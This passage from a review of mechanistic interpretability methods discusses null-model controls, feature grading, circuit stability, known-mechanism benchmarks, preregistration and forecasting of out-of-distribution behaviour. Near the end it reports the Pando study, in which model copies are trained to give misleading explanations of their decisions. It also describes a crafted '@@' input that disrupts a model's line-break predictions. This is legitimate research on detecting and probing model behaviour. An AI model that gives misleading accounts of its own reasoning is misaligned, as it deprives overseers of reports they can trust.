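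They also repeated an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, in which a probe estimates the latitude and longitude of a place from a model's activations for its name. They randomised the layers of a small model, Pythia-160m, but kept its trained lookup table for tokens. A probe using the table alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so the model does build up some knowledge of geography beyond what the table holds. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have attributed all of its geographic knowledge to the layers, including the part already in the table.

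A null model tests only for the effect of what it leaves out. Randomising all the weights shows whether training made a difference, while randomising everything except the lookup table shows whether the trained layers did. A result can pass either test without showing which of several rival mechanisms the network uses.

Researchers studying probes were already using random controls in 2018. These controls take little compute, and some need no more than one extra run of the network, but they have still not become routine.

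### Grading descriptions of features

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to describe, so researchers usually have language models describe them and grade the descriptions:

1. The researcher collects passages on which the feature is most active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "names of rivers".
3. A language model that sees only the description predicts which of some new passages activate the feature.
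4. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

SAEBench, a common set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses this kind of score, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). In a variant called "fuzzing", the researcher marks some of the words in each passage, and the language model predicts whether those words activate the feature. In "simulation", the original version and the one that takes the most compute, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score depends on how well its predictions correlate with the true values.

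In a typical example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) grades neurons instead of features. For each of 100 neurons, it used 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.61) for a minimal ordinary model and 0.866 for a model designed to keep few neurons active at once. An ordinary model as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

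A feature's interpretability score depends on the passages used to test it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on random passages than on a mixture that included the feature's strongest examples. A description based on the strongest examples may fit the weaker ones badly. The features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in the early layers.

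A more serious problem is that features from an untrained network can also score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and graded 100 features from each autoencoder by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. As a control, they ran the trained model with a fresh list of random numbers in place of each token, so no word had a stable identity. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows the grading does measure something.

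The score measures whether a description matches a feature's pattern of activity. A random network converts the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "river", and "the word river" is then an accurate description. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since any one concept is rare, and that random networks either preserve this structure or add to it, but they do not determine which.

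They did find a measure on which trained and random networks differ. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity spreads over different tokens:

entropy = − Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the activity that falls on each token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but not in the random ones.

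The scores separated trained from random networks somewhat better in the smallest models, and a 2023 study of a one-layer transformer had found a clear difference. So this safeguard seems weakest in larger models, which people most want to understand.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real data, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common, and the best design recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, that same design recovered 99.9%, while another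 recovered 3 of the 3,200.

They then trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, while keeping one half of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of how precisely features can be used to edit what the model recalls, these autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

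These autoencoders were not entirely random, since the other half of each could still learn. In one version even the restricted half could move, as long as every direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This still leaves room to learn, because a direction can reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting value. The results are strong evidence that the usual scores are insensitive, but weaker evidence that fully trained features are arbitrary.

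### Do circuits hold up statistically?

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, includes three strict tests of a circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. The tolerance is 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
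- Minimality: removing any connection should change performance more than removing a useless one. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The tests covered six circuits. Two belong to artificial networks that other researchers had built from a known program. Two more, both in GPT-2 small, are the indirect object circuit and a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two are the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which supplies the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

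| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is strict. A circuit that achieved 95% of the model's score on every input would fail, because it would score lower than the model every time. The independence test can be too lenient, because a circuit passes if the data do not show a connection, and a small sample is less likely to show one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real fault.

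However, the four natural circuits are not flukes. The two from GPT-2 matched the full model significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections did. But the circuit for later years could lose about half its connections without becoming less faithful, so it contains many connections that the task does not need.

These tests start from a finished circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, investigated whether an automatic search would find the same circuit twice. They used three standard language tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. From each set of prompts they drew 100 new sets by bootstrap resampling, which means picking prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. They ran the search again on each set and measured the overlap between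 every two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

The average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts or generating new ones from the same templates gave an average of about 0.8.

Changing the search settings could alter the circuit far more. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two reasonable configurations gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were shared (an overlap of 0.086). Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. A researcher who tried only one configuration would have had no reason to suspect that the other gave such a different circuit.

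Some of the other examples are weaker evidence. On the indirect object task, the overlap fell to 0.071, or one shared connection, but every circuit found for that task disagreed with the Llama model on at least 69% of inputs. Unstable results are unsurprising when none of the circuits describes the model well.

Part of the instability comes from the model, because a connection that matters for one sentence may matter little for another. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect by patching it, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Such measurements are slow, so most searches estimate the effects from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a very small change. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

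The estimates can also be wrong. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann compared gradient estimates with measured effects in five tiny transformers and found correlations ranging from −0.63 to 0.59. In three of the five, the parts with larger estimated effects tended to have smaller measured ones. Averaging the gradient over many steps between the normal activation and its replacement removed the problem. But Méloux and colleagues' searches already used similar averages, so better estimates alone may not make circuits stable.

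Redundancy is another possible reason that a circuit search gives different results on slightly different data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B. A search for the smallest circuit will include only one of them, and a small change in the data could change which one. It would be sensible to report that either is enough. When the input is 0, setting either part to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both parts can affect it.

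Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. The average they measured is well below that. They tested one family of search methods and counted all connections equally, so a circuit could still have a stable core while its other connections change. They also say that researchers seldom report how much a circuit varies. Interpretability is plainly behind physics in this respect, because physicists would not publish a measurement without its uncertainty.

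### Networks with known mechanisms

Interpretability researchers can calibrate their methods on a known mechanism by using Tracr, a program that translates a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer. Shi and colleagues used Tracr to make their two artificial networks. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the running proportion of x's, as in Miller and colleagues' example. Both passed all three tests, which is evidence that the tests do not reject a correct circuit.

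Tracr networks are unlike networks that have learned from data, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic networks by training ordinary ones to follow a given algorithm. They used interchange interventions during training and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the algorithm's. Parts outside the intended circuit could still influence the output, so they also penalised the network whenever swapping the activations of those parts changed the output.

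The collection contains 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they behaved as intended under every swap on the validation data. To check whether the networks were realistic, they ran a circuit search on them, on the Tracr originals and on networks trained freely on the same tasks. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the results on the new networks were consistently closer to those on the freely trained networks.

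Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, put a network with a known circuit alongside four ordinary language models. For the known circuit they could check which connections a method had found. The score is 1 if the method ranks every true connection above every false one, and about 0.5 if it guesses. For the ordinary models, they could measure only how closely the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 as the best result. Some of the scores for the indirect object task are:

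| Search method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Simple gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradient averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Tracing similar activations, without intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

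A method that succeeds in one column does not always succeed in the others, though averaging the gradient works well in all of them. Tracing similar activations does about as well as the simple gradient estimate on the known circuit, but hardly better than random choice on Qwen. Patching each connection in turn has the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that effects measured one at a time do not predict the effect of removing many connections at once. The columns also measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections, and only the first column would show the error.

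A second part of the benchmark concerns proposed variables inside a network, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If a model carries the way schoolchildren do, and a researcher replaces the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method, distributed alignment search, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in at most 65% of cases, compared with 58% for single neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. Over the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains its directions to maximise the score.

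A result of 65% is hard to interpret because the methods may have failed to find the carry, or the model may add in some other way. This is the experimenters' regress again, and calibrating on known circuits does not end it, just as artificial pulses did not end the argument with Joseph Weber. A method that cannot find a mechanism researchers built in is suspect, but finding it does not show that the method works on ordinary networks, which may not contain such a tidy circuit.

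### Predictions fixed in advance

None of these safeguards keeps a researcher from choosing, after seeing the data, which results count. Physicists prevent this with blind analysis, and medical researchers with preregistration. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure for interpretability called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data and tests it on networks that were not used to form it. The researcher then runs interventions with proper controls and finally tests whether the claim holds under quite different conditions without readjustment.

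Bugaud applied the procedure to small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. The hypothesis was about dimensions of the network's internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 fresh networks, 97.8% of the cases the registered rule picked out were correct, and the rule found 92.0% of all true cases. The more persuasive result is that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds, which shows that the procedure can reject hypotheses a researcher thought worth testing.

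Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) ran a larger study, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, on models that people use. They examined cases in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong in the middle of a calculation and does everything else correctly. They tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, matrix determinants and integration by parts. They used a first batch of 1,000 solutions to choose the layers, the direction in the activations that stands for a minus sign, and the pass marks. They then froze up to six predictions per model in a public record and scored them on 2,253 new solutions.

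Of 29 predictions, 23 passed. In all five models, the decision about the sign appeared mostly in the last quarter of the layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the minus direction from the activations corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new integration problems, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 sign in 923 attempts across the whole experiment. Subtracting the minus direction also made 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama's determinants wrong, but none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction evidently represents a minus sign rather than a mistake. In Phi-4, where the decision was at least as clearly concentrated in the late layers, the subtraction changed only about 4% of signs, which matched the frozen predictions.

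Agarwal and colleagues report all six failures and offer explanations for some of them. They attribute Gemma's narrow misses to the layers they had committed to scoring, and Qwen's one miss to an effect that had the wrong sign in the chosen layer but appeared as expected one layer later. These explanations may be correct, but without the frozen criteria the researchers could easily have counted the failures as successes without readers knowing.

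The 23 successes are also less impressive than 23 successes in physics would be. The pass marks came from the first batch, so most of the predictions were just that a pattern seen in 1,000 solutions would recur in the next 2,253 from the same models. This guards well against flukes, but it is a much weaker test than deriving a number from a theory before anyone has measured anything similar.

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied models that can use software tools and must first decide whether to answer, call a tool, ask for clarification or decline. One common mistake is to call a tool when the model should say that it cannot answer. For three models, Li and Li chose a direction that should correct this mistake, its strength and the conditions for using it before they opened the sealed test set. They compared it with 59 random directions of the same strength.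 None of the random directions did as well in any of the three models, which gives p = 1/60, or 0.017, the lowest value that 59 comparisons allow.

By that standard the intervention had worked. But Li and Li had also set ten conditions for claiming that it repaired the mistake, and they declined to make that claim for two of the three models. In Gemma-2-9B, the intervention changed 27 wrong decisions, of which 17 became right and 10 became wrong in some other way. The success rate was 63%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 81%. In an earlier experiment without sealed data, their intervention improved another model's results by a net 55 decisions, but reporting only that gain would have hidden the fact that it also made wrong 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched.

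Setting a pass mark in advance adds little if the account being tested cannot fail. McCann set four pass marks for an account of how a transformer with about 104,000 parameters keeps track of nested brackets. The account narrowly failed the only one it could have failed, with a difference in behaviour 1.74 times the permitted amount. It passed the other three because the predictions and the measurements were the same quantity by construction, as McCann acknowledges. When McCann applied the account to separately trained copies of the network, where it could fail, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.69, below the pass mark of 0.99.

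### Replication

An account of a mechanism that fails on separately trained copies of a network may still be correct for the original. Two copies can do the same computation in different coordinates, as two maps can show the same town with different directions at the top. McCann found that a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, largely aligned the activations of any two copies. The same held for nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m.

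A common argument that features are real relies on comparing two copies of a model. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each copy and compare the learned directions. If most of them match, the copies appear to have learned the same features. McCann reproduced the usual result, with 98% of features matching. But when an autoencoder trained on one copy was applied to the other, it reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant average would have. After a rotation to align the two copies' activations, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on.

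The two findings are hard to reconcile, because if the copies differ by a random rotation, their feature directions should too. In Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, a random direction's best match among some ten thousand others should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, but McCann's matches averaged more than 0.9. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder's directions tend to stay near their random starting values during training, which may explain the discrepancy. If both autoencoders started from the same values, their directions would match regardless of what the two networks had learned.

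## Can an explanation predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried?

When researchers ablate or patch part of a network, they learn what the network does after they have changed it. People who use a network give it new inputs without changing its internals, so they need predictions of how the unchanged network will respond. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction when they worked out that a stray bracket in a comment would make their model close a later list wrongly.

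Many predictions about new inputs can be made without explaining how the network works. If a network has been right on 99% of sentences of some kind, it will probably be right on the next one. Prediction is harder for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training inputs, because a good record on familiar inputs may not carry over. An explanation is useful for these inputs if it predicts behaviour better than the network's past record does. Karl Popper similarly called for risky tests of theories.

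### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. Half of the training strings were properly nested, such as "(())", and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "()))". Two rules fit these examples perfectly:

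- Counting: a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: a string is valid if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the way.

The string "())(" distinguishes the two rules. It has two opening and two closing brackets, so a network that only compares the totals will accept it. But the third bracket has no opening bracket to close, so a network that follows the nesting rule will reject it.

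All 270 networks got at least 99% of the familiar strings right. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Eighteen others accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this shortcut on the familiar strings, because it gives many wrong answers there. Networks with the same design sometimes differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of these strings they accepted, just because of their random starting weights or the order of the training examples. Accuracy on familiar strings was therefore almost useless for predicting which rule a network would follow.

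Li and colleagues based their forecasts on where each attention head attends at the end of a familiar string, where the network gives its verdict. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In "()))", the third and fourth positions are violations. Some heads consistently gave more attention to violations than to other positions, or consistently less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it separated the two in this way on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both, and they predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

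Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. However, about a third of the networks that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings had no such head.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out networks. They report the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

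| Basis of the forecast | New networks, same training settings | New networks, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When the held-out networks shared their settings with networks already seen, someone who knew only the settings could forecast better than someone who looked inside the networks. This is partly because a third of the networks had one layer, and none of those learned the nesting rule. Looking inside gave better forecasts only for a combination of depth and weight decay that the forecaster had not seen.

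The second row weakens the case that understanding produced the forecast. The general statistics include how concentrated a head's attention is and how much of it falls on the last tenth of the string. They contain nothing about nesting, yet a classifier trained on them did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. However, people can understand the rule about heads, and it required no training.

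Testing these networks on "())(" and a few similar strings is also an easier way to find out what they do. Predicting behaviour from a network's internals would be more useful if nobody knew which unfamiliar inputs to try, but Li and colleagues knew both rules before they started looking for attention heads.

### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, networks should follow the rule less well after the ablation. This happened in networks whose heads attend to violations on the unfamiliar strings. But many networks had another type of hierarchical head, called sign-matching, which attends to violations if the string ends in one and otherwise to the other positions. Networks with heads of this type on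 the unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule better after the ablation, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

This may be because all the unfamiliar strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so none ends in a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to positions without a violation. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

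The result is a little less paradoxical than it sounds, because the suppression appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecast classifies them by what they do on familiar ones. When heads are classified by what they do on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The two classifications differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who had correctly described such a head's role from familiar strings would have been wrong about its role on unfamiliar ones.

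The effect of ablation also depended on the data. On familiar strings, the networks lost only 0.6% of their accuracy on average, while on unfamiliar strings many changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, so a network that barely changed on familiar strings might change a great deal on unfamiliar ones. The correlation may be low partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a part that seems unimportant when ablated on familiar inputs may still matter on unfamiliar ones. Most ablation experiments on language models have used only familiar inputs.

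Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. In training, the networks saw sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", where the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary. A rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary therefore both give the right question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

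In 59 networks, at least one head in the first three layers gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention on most familiar sentences. Of these networks, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences too, and they made up 85% of all the networks that did. A forecast based on whether a network had such a head was therefore right for about 57 of the 79 networks, or 72%. Predicting that every network would move the main auxiliary would have been right 67% of the time, since about 53 did. Ablating the heads changed the results by less than a percentage point, so here the attention pattern neither produced nor suppressed the rule. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the reversal in the bracket networks as "a proof of existence", not a general result.

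A sign can predict an event without causing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but smashing the barometer would not change the weather. Fire engines outside a building suggest that it is on fire, but sending them away would make the fire worse. Li and colleagues accept such signs because they take an instrumentalist view, on which a theory must predict observations but need not describe the true mechanism.

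The drawback is that someone has to establish that the sign is reliable. Li and colleagues could do so because they had hundreds of networks that had learned the same task and knew how each one treated the unfamiliar strings. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a large commercial model trained with different random seeds.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

For a single model, causal evidence seems to be more useful. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mostly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tried to predict whether its answer to a particular question would be correct. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses a variable that earlier experiments have located inside the model. In the indirect object task, the variable is the position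 of the right name, first or second. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new sentence, and save its answer and the part of its activations that carries the position.
2. Patch that part into runs on other sentences, which the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check how reliably the model now chooses the name in the position that its answer to the new sentence implies.

If an explanation reliably predicts a model's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, the model probably reached its answer by its usual mechanism, and the answer is probably right. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its answer another way.

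Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence (the probability it gives to the words of its answer) and with probes that read activations without regard to their causal role. They used five tasks, each with two unfamiliar versions, and again scored the methods by AUROC. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten unfamiliar versions, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods achieved.

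With ordinary names, both approaches did well on the indirect object task, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 and confidence 0.935. With the names of ancient Chinese poets, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.997, but confidence scored at most 0.767. In another task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two others. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency symbol, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 and confidence 0.631.

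The gap was smaller on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. When Huang and colleagues added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A", confidence scored 0.770 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.810. On the unaltered questions, confidence was slightly better. Huang and colleagues think this is because they knew only the mechanism for choosing a lettered option, which is the same for law and algebra, and not how the model works out the answers.

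An experiment on naming a city's country shows how the advantage depends on the size of the shift. The model saw two examples before answering. In the unfamiliar versions, both example cities were in one country and the city it was asked about was in another, which misled the model more with some countries than with others.

| Country in both examples | Model's accuracy (90% normally) | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, counterfactual simulation |
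|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Looking inside the model gave no information beyond its stated probabilities in the Vietnam case, but a lot in the Suriname case. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar settings in which accuracy fell noticeably, so their average may overstate the benefit on inputs that people happen to try.

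The method also checks an answer after the model has given it, which is less than predicting behaviour on an input nobody has run. It works only if someone has already worked out an algorithm for the task. Other behavioural evidence is available besides confidence. One could ask the same question in several wordings and see whether the answer changes, which would need no access to the activations.

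These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who predicted which of many networks had learned a rule, whereas Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from one network would be wrong. A harmless side effect of learning can reveal whether a network has learned a rule. It is less reliable for predicting wrong answers, because on an unfamiliar input it may no longer occur together with the computation that produces the answer.

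A causal role does not guarantee predictive value. Huang and colleagues found that directions in the activations with higher interchange intervention accuracy usually predicted the model's errors better, but some directions in the earlier layers had strong causal effects and predicted errors badly. This is probably because the model correctly computes the quantities those directions represent whether or not its final answer is right.

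### An input designed to mislead the model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tried a more direct test in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the number of characters in the current line, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with a space would bring the line to 51. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

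According to Gurnee and colleagues, several attention heads help measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. To find a weakness, the researchers looked at what the same heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to code, the heads sometimes attended to the symbol "@@" instead of the previous line break. This makes sense in a diff, because the text that counts towards the line may start after the symbol. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected that "@@" in ordinary prose would draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the count.

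The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. As predicted, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The symbol also caused the model to answer incorrectly when asked which of two pieces of text was shorter.

Nobody would have expected this from the model's record, because it had learned to break lines in the right places at every width from 15 to 150 characters. The prediction was therefore risky by Popper's standard. It also concerned a widely used model and could be tested with an input alone, without changing the model's internals.

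As a control, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. A few pairs lowered the probability much more, and most of these, such as ">>", also come from code. In general, the pairs that disrupted the heads' attention more also changed the prediction more, which supports the proposed mechanism.

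The control also shows that someone without an explanation could have found such inputs by trying a few hundred pairs. The explanation shortened the search and gave a reason for the result. Gurnee and colleagues predicted only that "@@" would disrupt the line break, not by how much or which other pairs would do the same.

### Circuits on new versions of a task

Circuits found by automatic search have a mixed record on new data. The indirect object circuit still worked after a mild change, when *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in the sentences with new ones, such as "harbor" and "coin".

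In *From Correlation to Cause*, the logit difference fell only from 3.73 to 3.47, and patching the main name mover had almost the same effect as before. Someone extrapolating from behaviour would have expected this too, since the places and objects are irrelevant to the answer.

Predicting behaviour is harder when the new inputs differ more from those used to find the explanation. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 versions of four standard tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter but not what counts as a right answer. For each version, they searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested it on related versions. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful on the new version than that version's own circuit, by more than random variation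 could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

In one task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a particular box contains. Rai and colleagues used questions about the first object to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The circuits for the first and eighth objects shared 41% of their combined connections, while circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76%. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, however, transferred in every case.

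A circuit may fail to transfer to a new version of a task that the model can still do. Rai and colleagues used only tasks that each model does reasonably well. Someone who knew that Qwen answers questions about the first object correctly might well predict its answers about the eighth more accurately by assuming they would also be correct than by relying on the first circuit.

A circuit with high faithfulness can still have this problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on the addition problems. The search had evidently combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which was not apparent from that circuit's faithfulness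 scores.

Choosing the most faithful circuit can even make predictions worse. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from automatic searches and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out inputs, by an average of 11.75 percentage points in one group of such pairs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy by leaving out components that are not needed consistently when the search examples change. The resulting circuits were smaller and worked better on out-of-distribution data, in both image models and GPT-2.

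### How much does looking inside add?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much evidence from inside a model adds to evidence from its behaviour. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a copy might be given ten facts about a car, such as its price and colour, and decide whether to buy it by a rule that used only one to four of them. The researchers gave a second language model, GPT-5.1, ten of the copy's decisions and asked it to work out the rule. A third model then applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases. In some trials, they also gave GPT-5.1 the output of an interpretability tool for the same ten decisions.

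Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the copies to explain their decisions honestly, a third to give a misleading explanation, and a third to give none. The table shows the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
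| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a computer search for fitting rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, was the most useful tool, adding four to six points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing describe a model's internals in much more detail but gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the autoencoder features mostly reflected either which facts were present or nothing relevant. The features hardly ever reflected whether the copy's rule used those facts.

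The last row suggests that even the gain from relevance patching came partly from better reasoning. In that trial, a program that knew the general form of the rules searched for ones that fitted the ten decisions. Without access to the copy's internals, it came within about three points of relevance patching, and within 0.2 points when the explanations were misleading. But examining the internals helped more when there were fewer decisions to work from. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching improved the predictions by about ten points for the copies that gave no explanation or a misleading one.

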